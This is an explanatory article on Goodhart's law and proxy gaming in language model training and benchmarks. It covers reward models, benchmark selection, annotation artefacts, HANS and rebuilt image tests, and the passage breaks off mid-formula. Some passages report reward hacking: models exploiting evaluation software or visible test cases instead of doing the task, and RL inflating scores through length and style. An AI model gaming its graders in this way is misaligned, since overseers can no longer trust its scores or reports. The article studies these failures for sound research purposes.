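# How optimising a test score changes what language models learn: Goodhart effects and proxy gaming in language model capabilities

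## What a proxy is and how language models come to be optimised for one

A language model is a computer program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Chatbots, coding assistants and automated research tools run on such models. Developers want qualities such as mathematical skill, reliable knowledge and helpful answers, but they cannot measure these directly. They therefore use something they can count, such as the share of exam questions that a model gets right. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they want, and the true goal is the skill or quality that the proxy should track.

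Proxies do little harm when people only observe them. Problems begin when developers try to raise a proxy score by training a model on it, tuning settings against it or keeping the highest-scoring of many candidates. Optimisation pressure is how hard they try to raise it. Under this pressure, a score can rise because the model has memorised answers or exploits a fault in the grading, and the skill may not have improved at all. The tendency of a measure to become less useful as a measure once it becomes a target is called Goodhart's law.

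### Where the law comes from

Goodhart's law began as an aside about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by managing the money supply, and each targeted the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relation to incomes and prices. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, most severely for the measures chosen as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that any such relation "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In an encyclopedia entry that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called this a humorous, throwaway line with only limited observation behind it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The social scientist Donald Campbell had made a similar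 point about public administration in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), where he held that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts what it is meant to monitor. Diane Ravitch's blog post *What Is Campbell's Law?* (2012) applies this to schools, where high-stakes testing leads to cheating and to teaching to the test. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) grants that Campbell arguably came first, and distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure makes it fail.

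Bankers and teachers respond to a target because they gain from meeting it, but machine learning optimises a target without any such motive. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, point out that textbooks define training a neural network as searching for settings that lower a cost function. The measure is therefore the target by definition, and training favours any change that lowers it, whether or not the designers intended it.

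### What each stage of training optimises

Pretraining comes first. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The training program then compares this forecast with the token that actually follows and computes a loss:

loss = −ln p(actual next token | preceding text)

The loss is 0.69 when the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 when it gave it one in a hundred. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average loss. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents how the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence made six open models. The team trained the largest in this way on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, then continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion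 tokens of more carefully chosen material.

Next-word loss is a useful proxy because a program can hardly predict text about chemistry or French grammar well without learning some of both. But it rewards likely text, which may not be a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model that had only been pretrained. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Web pages do run on like this, so the output was consistent with what next-word loss rewards.

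Fine-tuning trains the model to answer requests. Developers collect examples of requests with good replies and train the model on them with the same next-word loss, now computed only on the replies. The proxy at this stage is how closely the model's output resembles the replies that someone chose to include.

Imitation teaches a model particular answers, but not which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning (RL) addresses this by scoring the model's own answers and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the method OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT, the score came from human approval. Raters compared answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the developers used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a rater would prefer. They then trained the language model against those predictions on about 31,000 prompts. The reward model's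 prediction stands in for the rater's approval in a controlled setting, which in turn stands in for the satisfaction of later users. According to Lambert, even a reward model trained almost perfectly with present tools correlates with usefulness at best.

For some tasks, an automatic check can replace the human rater. A program compares the model's final number with the answer key, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Lambert and colleagues named this approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in their 2024 work on the open model Tülu 3, and DeepSeek made it famous with its R1 model. Flattery is less likely to raise a model's score when the check is automatic than when a person does the rating. The check is still a proxy, because a model can reach the right number through a wrong argument, and a program can pass every test but fail on inputs the tests leave out.

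The balance between these stages has shifted towards RL. Lambert puts R1's RL training at 147,000 GPU hours, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the model underneath. By 2026, single experiments on how RL scales could use 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. Models are therefore optimised more for raters' approval and automatic checks than they were when training was almost entirely pretraining.

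### Scores that steer development from outside

Developers also optimise scores that they never train models on. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) traces the method to a simple procedure: split the data into a training part and a test part, let people build whatever they like from the training part, and rank the results on the test part. Competition on such tests is now the "iron rule" of machine learning, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which borrows the phrase from Hardt. New methods gain acceptance largely by beating the best existing score.

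Benchmark scores can influence even the choice of pretraining data. The K2 Team used them to choose the mixture for trillions of tokens of training text. It had three candidates, one heavy in web text, one in mathematics and one in examples of the fine-tuning kind, and wanted the one with the best average over 13 benchmarks. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, the fine-tuning-heavy mixture scored 40.5 and the web-heavy one 36.6, but the team did not trust that order to hold at full size. It trained 33 models of that size or smaller on each mixture, fitted curves to their losses, and extrapolated to a model of 31.2 billion parameters. The predicted order was reversed, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mixture and 55.1 for the fine-tuning-heavy one, and the team adopted the web-heavy mixture. The forecast was itself a proxy, extrapolated to about 20 times the size of the largest model used to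 fit the curves and about 340 times the longest training run. To guard against contamination (test questions in the training data), the team also deleted documents that overlapped with the benchmarks it reported, but it still chose the mixture by its predicted benchmark average.

Other methods tie training more closely to the test. *AutoMixer* (2025) selects training data automatically, using one set of evaluation tasks both to guide the selection and to produce the final results. The paper presents this as an advantage because it aligns training with evaluation, but it also means that the reported score comes from tasks that helped shape the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a less direct version, in which developers repeatedly evaluate a model and adjust its settings until information about the benchmark has leaked into their decisions. Lambert reports that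 laboratories "hillclimb" in this way on a few evaluations of their choice, and do not disclose which ones they use for this or which they keep apart as a true test. An outsider comparing two published scores therefore cannot know how strongly developers optimised for either one.

Selecting models by a score can inflate that score even when the models have not improved. Lambert cites standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points for most evaluations of reasoning models under a constant set-up. If ten equally good versions are measured with that much noise, the highest score will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the mean by luck alone. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a 2010 finding by Cawley and Talbot that selection by a noisy criterion can produce errors as large as the differences between the methods being compared. Selection can also find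 real gains. In one run of *RSIBench-Data* (2026), a test of research on training data, the data changed over successive rounds and the tenth version of the model was selected on development scores. It scored 49.17 per cent on the official run of AIME, a mathematics competition, which was below its peak during development but far above the 30.00 per cent of the model it started from.

Training on a reward and selecting by a benchmark therefore belong to the same subject. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) survey 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and treat both as cases in which optimisation pressure exposes a mismatch between proxy and goal. They caution that this resemblance does not prove that all such failures have one cause.

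### Surface strategy and genuine ability

If a score can rise without the skill it is meant to measure, something other than the score is needed to tell whether the skill has improved. In an invented example, a teacher publishes a test of 100 questions, each asking for the sum of two two-digit numbers, together with the answers. The answer to 30 of the questions is 100. Three programs take the test. The first is a lookup table that stores the published questions with their answers and returns nothing for any other question. The second always guesses the most common answer, 100. The third adds the numbers column by column, carrying where necessary.

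The teacher then writes 100 new sums of the same kind, with no repeats. As before, 30 of them come to 100. Finally, the teacher writes 100 sums with five-digit numbers.

| Program | Public test | Fresh two-digit sums | Five-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Commonest answer | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Addition | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The lookup table and the adding program get the same score on the public test, so a developer can't use that score to choose between them. Fresh sums expose the lookup table but don't lower the guesser's score, because its 30 points come from the teacher's habit, which carries over to every test the teacher writes. The guesser loses those points only on the test with larger numbers. A program could also combine the two tricks by looking up the answers it has stored and guessing 100 for the rest. It would score 100 on the public test, 30 on the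 fresh sums and 0 on the larger numbers, and someone who saw only the fresh test might think it had learned to add, but badly.

A surface strategy scores well on a test but fails when the test is changed in a way that still requires the same skill. Genuine ability is performance that holds up under such changes. Both definitions concern behaviour, so neither requires a view on whether a machine understands arithmetic. The skill has to stay the same because the adding program would fail a multiplication test even if it could add. It is easy to tell whether a new set of sums requires the same skill, but people can reasonably disagree about which changes preserve the skill in reading comprehension or legal reasoning. Much of the argument over what language models can do comes from that disagreement.

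*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes a fixed benchmark in statistical terms, as a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, meaning one pool of possible questions with its own regularities. A high score establishes that the model has a low error rate on that pool, but cannot by itself establish how the model will perform once the pool changes. One can accept this without sharing the paper's wider scepticism about machines.

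### Overfitting and proxy failure

The lookup table is overfitted, meaning that it has fitted the particular sample and missed the pattern. Here the measure is right but the sample is too small. If the goal is only to add two-digit numbers, more data solves the problem completely, because there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of them and a table with all 8,100 entries never errs. In proxy failure, the measure itself is wrong. If the goal is addition in general, the full table still fails on the first five-digit sum, and testing it on more two-digit sums will not reveal that failure. Lambert makes the same distinction for reward models. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised one really does get better at scoring well with the reward model, for instance by giving long, confident answers that are unhelpful.

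Thomas and Uminsky describe a medical case in which the measure was at fault. Researchers used a model to find which factors in patients' records best predicted a stroke, and these included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. The records listed stroke diagnoses rather than strokes themselves, and people have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. The model had therefore largely learned to identify people who see doctors, and training it on ten times as many records would have made it better at that.

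This distinction bears on the most reassuring evidence about benchmarks. A test often remains reliable after thousands of people have consulted it repeatedly, even though in theory it should quickly become unreliable. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) examined over a hundred contests on the platform Kaggle, where competitors see their rank on one hidden test set throughout and the organisers decide the result on another, used once. It compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) adds that when researchers rebuilt well-known image-recognition tests from new pictures, accuracy shifted but the models largely kept their relative progress. It also mentions Blum and Hardt's explanation that a leaderboard has to track only the best result so far, which demands less of the test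 data than scoring every entry accurately.

These results are evidence that reuse alone does not ruin a benchmark. They are much weaker evidence about proxy failure, because they compare a test with a fresh test of the same kind, and the program that always answers 100 would score the same on both.

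## 2018: four ways in which optimising a measure breaks it

Always guessing 100 works because the measure is faulty, and measures can be faulty in several ways. Manheim and Garrabrant classify four, building on a blog post Garrabrant wrote in 2017. They imagine a regulator who wants some goal G but can observe only a measure M, and so keeps whatever scores above a threshold on M. In language model development, the regulator is usually the developer, who chooses among models, answers or training methods. They define a Goodhart effect as what happens when this kind of optimisation makes the statistical relation between M and G collapse.

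Regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection by score alone. Causal effects arise when the regulator changes things instead of choosing among them, and adversarial effects arise when another agent has its own goals.

### Regressional: high scores contain luck

Suppose a developer tests many models and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score depends on both skill and luck, so the top scorer is probably skilful and probably lucky. Let G be a model's skill and M its score, both measured relative to the average across all the models, and let M = G + ξ, where ξ is an error independent of skill. Assume G and ξ are normally distributed with mean zero and variances σ²G and σ²ξ.

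The covariance of G and M is σ²G, because the error is unrelated to skill, and the variance of M is σ²G + σ²ξ. Let b = σ²G / (σ²G + σ²ξ). The difference G − bM then has zero covariance with M, which for these Gaussian quantities means that the two are independent. Learning that M = m therefore leaves the expected value of G − bM at zero, and so

E[G | M = m] = bm = m · σ²G / (σ²G + σ²ξ)

If skill and error have equal variance, b is one half. A model that scores 10 points above the average will then, on average, be only 5 points better than the average model and score only 5 points above the average on a second test.

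Small mathematics tests can be worse than this. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the chance element in a model's choice of words. Scores varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. The 2024 AIME has 30 questions, so one extra right answer adds 3.3 points. If the candidates' true abilities had a standard deviation of 5 points and the error in a single run had one of 10, b would be 25/125, and a 10-point lead would represent 2 points of ability. Averaging four runs would halve the error and raise the 2 points to 5. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a training method called self-distillation, recommends such averages, with a confidence interval. Averaging reduces the error from randomness in the model's choice of words, but not from which 30 questions the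 examiners set.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, calls regressional effects the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the discount. If every score has the same amount of error, the discount doesn't change the ranking, so the top scorer is still the best choice. If the amount of error differs between scores, the discount can reverse the order. For example, with the same spread of abilities as before, a model 10 points ahead on a single run has an expected lead of 2, while one 6 points ahead on a four-run average has an expected lead of 3.

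Under this formula, the goal keeps rising with the measure, but more slowly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that the formula also holds approximately for errors with other distributions, provided they are small and bounded. In their experiments, however, optimising against a reward model eventually lowered quality, so they concluded that either the errors were of a different kind or another variant was at work. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful depends on how common very large errors are.

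### Extremal: the relation fails outside the usual range

A measure can track a goal well in ordinary conditions and fail outside them. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this happens. The regulator may have inferred an overly simple rule from a narrow range of conditions, or conditions may actually change past some point, as when the wind is stronger than the instrument measuring it can tolerate.

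Suppose the quality of an answer x hundred words long is x − 0.1x². Up to 200 words the squared term is small, so a developer who sees only answers this short may well conclude that longer is better. But quality peaks at 500 words and falls back to zero at 1,000.

Language models provide a real example, because the probability a model assigns to a piece of text tracks quality only up to a point. Probability is a plausible measure of quality because the model learned from human writing, so likelier text should resemble that writing more closely. For *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), 146 crowdworkers rated 100 sentences that covered a wide range of likelihoods. Ratings rose with likelihood and then fell, a pattern the paper calls the likelihood trap. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar result from comparing methods of generating text.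 Beam search, which looks for highly likely continuations, averaged 2.00 on a five-point scale, the lowest of the methods compared, while human text averaged 3.26.

A biased coin helps to explain this. If it lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but 100 tosses will almost certainly give a mixture of heads and tails. Human writing also mixes predictable and less predictable words, so text that always uses the most likely next word is not typical of it. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) cites a 2022 finding that ratings start to fall near the average unpredictability, or entropy, of human text.

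### Causal: pushing the measure bypasses the goal

Informative answers tend to be longer and better. If length and quality are correlated only because information increases both, a developer who rewards length will get padding. Choosing the longest of ten ordinary answers is still likely to yield an informative one, because the developer has not changed what made it long.

Manheim and Garrabrant list three points at which a regulator can interfere. The first is a shared cause. For example, a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking acts on a shared cause of their scores in two tests, which weakens the correlation between the scores. The second is a step between the goal and the measure, and the third is the measure itself, as when a teacher changes the grades. Interfering at either of the last two points changes the measure but may not change the goal.

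*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined answer length in three settings where developers train models on human preferences. RL raised the reward largely by making answers longer, and rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement over models that had only been fine-tuned. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that style can also raise scores. When developers train a model against a grader that scores each step of its reasoning, the scores can become nearly perfect while accuracy stagnates, and some of the gain in score comes from style.

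Length has some value, however. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that raters often prefer thorough explanations, and that users sometimes ask for longer answers. A correlation between length and reward therefore doesn't show how much of the preference is a mistake. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the rank correlation was between 0.27 and 0.37 for three 8-billion-parameter reward models. A correction meant to reduce the bias made no clear difference for two of them and raised the correlation for the third from 0.37 to 0.44.

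An experiment can separate the effects of length and information by changing only the length, for instance by adding filler to an answer and asking raters to compare the versions. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same idea to training by adding a term that discourages a reward model from relying on length. This worked better than combining an ordinary reward model with a penalty for long answers. Training methods need controls too. *One Symptom, Three Levers* notes that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, a widely used open family from Alibaba. A developer therefore can't credit a gain on Qwen to a new reward without comparing it with a random one.

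### Adversarial: another agent exploits the measure

Adversarial effects involve a second agent who knows how the regulator will choose. Sometimes the agent already has a different aim and arranges matters so that the regulator's choice serves that aim. In other cases the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money.

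With published benchmarks, the regulator is the customer who compares scores, and the agent is the developer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* names three ways in which a benchmark comes to measure the optimisation itself: training on public data that contains the test items, selective reporting, and tuning to the raters' preferences. In selective reporting, a developer might test ten versions privately and publish only the highest score. This selects for luck, so a customer who applies the discount for a single run will discount too little.

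The agent can also be the model itself. In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a measure actively, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. In 2026 Ulurmak and Kurban cited a report by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, on systems that exploited the evaluation software or visible test cases instead of doing the task. Whether such a model has an aim of its own is debatable, since RL with a faulty grader makes exploitation more likely even if the model has no intention to exploit anything.

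### Why the remedies differ

| Variant | Language model example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The best of many scores on a 30-question test | Discount the score, or measure again |
| Extremal | The likeliest text, which people rate poorly | Limit the pressure |
| Causal | Padding an answer to make it longer | Change the measure alone and see whether the goal moves |
| Adversarial | Publishing only the luckiest version | Secure the measure with hidden questions and protected graders |

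A remedy for one variant can be useless or harmful when applied to another. Repeating a test averages out luck, but a grader biased towards long answers will score the padded one higher every time. Discounting scores doesn't help with extremal effects, because the most extreme candidate still ranks first when every score is halved. A developer can limit optimisation pressure by stopping training early, or by choosing at random from the best tenth of the candidates instead of taking the first. This gives some protection at the extremes, but if luck is the only problem, it loses real gains, because the top scorer is then the best choice. Hidden questions stop developers from training on the answers, but they don't correct a reward model that gives longer answers higher scores.

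The remedy therefore depends on the diagnosis, which is often difficult. Several mechanisms could cause a model's score to drop when someone reformats the question. Ulurmak and Kurban treat the four variants as "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", and reserve causal language for studies that vary the optimisation and measure both the proxy and an independent target. An adversarial explanation is weaker if the suspicious behaviour disappears once researchers control for misunderstood prompts, ordinary changes in the data and grader errors.

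### Overlap and prediction

Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the variants often occur together. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two of them. The effect is extremal if longer answers stop being better beyond some length, and causal if length was never what made them better.

An experiment on legal questions shows how hard it can be to separate the variants. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained the model Qwen3-8B with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words, but not correct answers. On 320 yes-or-no questions, the average answer grew from 107 words to 193, and accuracy fell from 50.0 per cent, which is chance, to 7.2 per cent. One could call this a causal effect, because citing cases does not make an answer right, or an extremal one, because the reward kept increasing with length beyond the 256 tokens at which the software cut every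 answer off.

The share of answers with a properly formatted verdict fell from 90.0 to 10.9 per cent, which accounts for the whole loss of accuracy. When the trained model gave a verdict, it was right 65.7 per cent of the time, up from 55.6 per cent before training, but the later figure is based on only about 35 answers. Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet tell whether the model learned to avoid giving a verdict or simply reached the length limit first. They suggest testing it again with a higher limit.

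The categories are also of different kinds, since regressional, extremal and causal describe how the relation between measure and goal breaks, while adversarial describes who breaks it. Manheim and Garrabrant explain that, in the adversarial case, the second agent works by producing or worsening the other three effects. Regressional effects also fit their general definition poorly. The formula applies equally at scores of 5 and 50, so the measure was imperfect from the start and its relation to the goal has not collapsed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) instead sorts failures by what the model exploits, which may be surface features of an answer, the reward model's internal representations, the evaluator or the surrounding software. That is more useful for deciding which component to repair, but less useful for working out why a score diverged from a skill.

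Neither classification predicts when a measure will fail. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a limit on optimisation. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but not evidence that a breaking point is near. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the target, and that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. In one controlled setting, Gao and colleagues were able to predict the effect of stronger optimisation from curves fitted to weaker optimisation.

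### What is wrong with pursuing a proxy?

The taxonomy assumes that pursuing a proxy can do harm. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), the philosopher Neth agrees that something goes wrong but finds it "not entirely clear what the problem is". A proxy leaves things out by definition, but it may still lead to better decisions than a true goal that nobody can measure.

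Neth's answer starts from a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In the model, the world has several features, each of which uses up limited resources, and the proxy counts only some of them. Maximising the proxy drives every uncounted feature to its lowest possible level, because lowering an uncounted feature frees resources that can be used for a counted one, which raises the proxy.

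This need not make things worse overall. In Neth's example, the features are happiness x and beauty y, the true value is x + y, and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with neither feature below zero. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness gives about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This lowers the total if the world starts with 3 of each, from 6 to 4.25, but raises it if the world starts with 2 of each, from 4 to 4.25.

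Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance to identify the harmful cases. The condition holds when some feature that the proxy doesn't count is above its minimum today, and any state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today's, however good the other features are. Maximising the proxy must then lead to a worse state than today's.

The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends heavily on the condition that nothing can compensate for losing the uncounted feature, which needs evidence for each proxy. Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment meets this condition fairly well, because a legal answer without a verdict is of little use, however many cases it cites. Their reward did not count whether an answer contained a verdict. The verdict had to share 256 tokens with rewarded words, and it nearly vanished.

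The model fits pretraining less well, because the features do not simply compete there. Knowledge of chemistry indirectly helps lower next-word loss, and giving it up would not necessarily free resources that could lower the loss. The trade-off the theorem depends on may therefore not exist, in which case a skill the proxy doesn't count can improve along with the proxy.

Neth also concedes that the theorem concerns the end of the process and does not show how soon harm begins. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a contrasting result for limited optimisers, called Goldilocks' Law. Even when a designer can convey only a little information about the true goal, some proxy improves on the present state if the agent pursuing it is weak enough. The objection therefore applies to pursuing a proxy without limit, and Neth accepts that moderate use may be harmless. Neth considers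 stopping once performance on the true goal starts to decline, but developers who cannot observe that performance directly may not notice the decline in time.

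## 2018–2020: models that passed language tests by surface cues

In 2018 researchers found that a model could score well on natural language inference, then a standard test of language understanding, by picking up cues in the wording of the questions. In this task, the model reads two sentences and must decide whether the second, the hypothesis, follows from the first, the premise. For example, given the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" is an entailment, because it must be true. The claim that she sells the sticks to support her family is neutral, because it may or may not be true, and the claim that she takes no money for them is a contradiction.

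### Half the question was often enough

For the two main datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suspected that the workers' writing habits revealed the labels. They trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of adjacent words. Without the premises, it could not judge whether the hypotheses followed from them. It still scored 67.0 per cent on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label would score 34.3. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9 and 52.3 per cent, against about 35 for the most common label.

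The workers took shortcuts when writing sentences. They produced entailments by making the premise vaguer, so that a dog became an "animal" and a beach became "outdoors". They produced neutral sentences by adding a reason or an adjective, and contradictions by writing "nobody" or by saying that people were asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged these shortcuts, because their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors". No single word revealed many answers, but the cues were strong together. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts.

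Gururangan and colleagues divided each test into easy pairs, which the simple classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong, to find out whether more capable models also used these cues. The best of three leading models scored 93.4 per cent on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7 per cent on the hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The drop supports this, although some hard pairs may be hard for other reasons. The leading models must also have made some use of the premise, because a model that used only the classifier's cues would have failed nearly all the hard pairs.

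Deleting the easy pairs from the data can replace one cue with another. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining sentences with "no" are all neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a cue for those labels.

### HANS: a test built to make the cues fail

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) began with specific rules that a model might have learned. In MultiNLI's training data, they counted 2,419 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and does not in the other 261. A model that always answers "entailment" in such cases is right 89 per cent of the time, so training does little to make it learn the grammar that decides the rest. The exceptions are also weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation only in the premise, which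 a model could use as a second cue.

Their test, HANS, targets three such rules, or heuristics. For each one, they wrote five sentence templates in which the rule gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model could not use the likelihood of an event to get the answer. They also made sure the verbs appeared in the training data. The table gives the results for BERT, a pretrained language model from Google. They fine-tuned it on MultiNLI, where it scored 84 per cent.

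| Heuristic | Assumes that a premise entails | Example of a wrong inference | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
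| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent in every cell. BERT averaged about 55 per cent across all six, so a single overall score would have looked like guesswork and hidden a consistent error. BERT was never right when the hypothesis merely swapped the subject and object. Crowd workers averaged 76 per cent on a sample of HANS, and three linguists averaged 97 per cent. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailments and non-entailments, so the heuristics probably don't explain their mistakes.

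McCoy and colleagues blame the training data more than the model. Earlier work had shown that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Training on MultiNLI had apparently not taught it to use that information for inference. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, an increase of about 8 per cent, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100 per cent.

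That result alone could mean that BERT had memorised the templates, so they retrained it with some templates left out. It did well on several of the missing kinds. But when the only passives in the added data were non-entailments, it got every entailed passive sentence wrong, probably because it had learned to use the passive voice as a new surface cue for non-entailment. On another group's test, which used comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", the extra data raised accuracy on non-entailed short sentences from 28 to 73 per cent, but on long ones only from 26 to 33.

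### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of this sort, in language and elsewhere, have the same structure. They use "shortcut" for surface strategies that also work on new data of the same kind, like that of the program that always answers 100.

They demonstrate this with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but did no better than chance when the shapes were in other positions, because it had learned to classify them by position. A rule based on shape would have fitted the training pictures equally well. So would a rule that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller,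 and nothing in the data showed which rule the researchers wanted.

Real data contain similar coincidences. Cows usually stand on grass, and image classifiers have failed to recognise cows on a beach. One pneumonia detector learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. Its accuracy was surprisingly low at new hospitals. Networks learn such rules partly because the usual loss function tends to stop them learning more once they have found a simple predictor.

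Geirhos and colleagues borrow a rule from animal psychology to argue that nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain its score. In one maze experiment, for example, rats seemed to distinguish colours surprisingly well until researchers controlled for the smell of the paint. The rule is a sensible one about the burden of proof, but showing that a shortcut could explain a score does not prove that the model used it. That takes a test on which the shortcut and the ability give different answers, such as HANS or the reworded and counterfactual tasks of later years.

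They also recommend tests on which most current models struggle. Such tests are useful for research, but they give a biased picture of reliability. Questions chosen because models fail them do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use.

### Rebuilding the tests

Researchers also feared that years of reuse had made the tests less reliable through adaptive overfitting. A team that keeps every change that raises its test score may end up with a model that suits the particular items in the test, even though the model never trained on them.

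In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether image classifiers stayed as accurate on new test sets. They made these for CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, and for the much larger ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9 per cent to 72.2.

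A drop could come from chance, from adaptation to the old items, or from a difference between the old and new pictures. Chance was too small an effect, at about one point either way for the 10,000 new ImageNet pictures. Adaptation should have hurt later models most, because they came after more years of tuning on the same test. In fact the more accurate models, which were mostly the later ones, lost less. Straight lines fitted the results well:

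CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

By the first line, two models that scored 90 and 95 per cent on the old CIFAR-10 test would score about 79 and 88 on the new one, so the better model's lead would grow from 5 points to about 9. The order of the models barely changed. The model that led on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, and AlexNet, whose 2012 victory set off the deep learning boom, stayed in 64th place.

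The remaining explanation is the choice of images. Recht and colleagues asked crowd workers to pick out the images that showed a given class, and recorded what share of workers picked each one. They then built three versions of the new ImageNet test with different average shares, all with correct labels. Models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test when the average share was 73 per cent, 3.2 points lower at 85 per cent, and 2.1 points higher at 93 per cent. Image selection, which few readers of a benchmark table would think to ask about, moved the scores by about 14 points.

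The experiment is good evidence against the more serious worry, that the progress of those years existed only on the old test. It doesn't rule out every kind of adaptive overfitting, because the lines would look the same if reuse had inflated all the scores by the same amount.

Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of how scores can change while rankings hold. Give each classifier a skill s and each picture a difficulty τ, and let the chance of a right answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², average accuracy is

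accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

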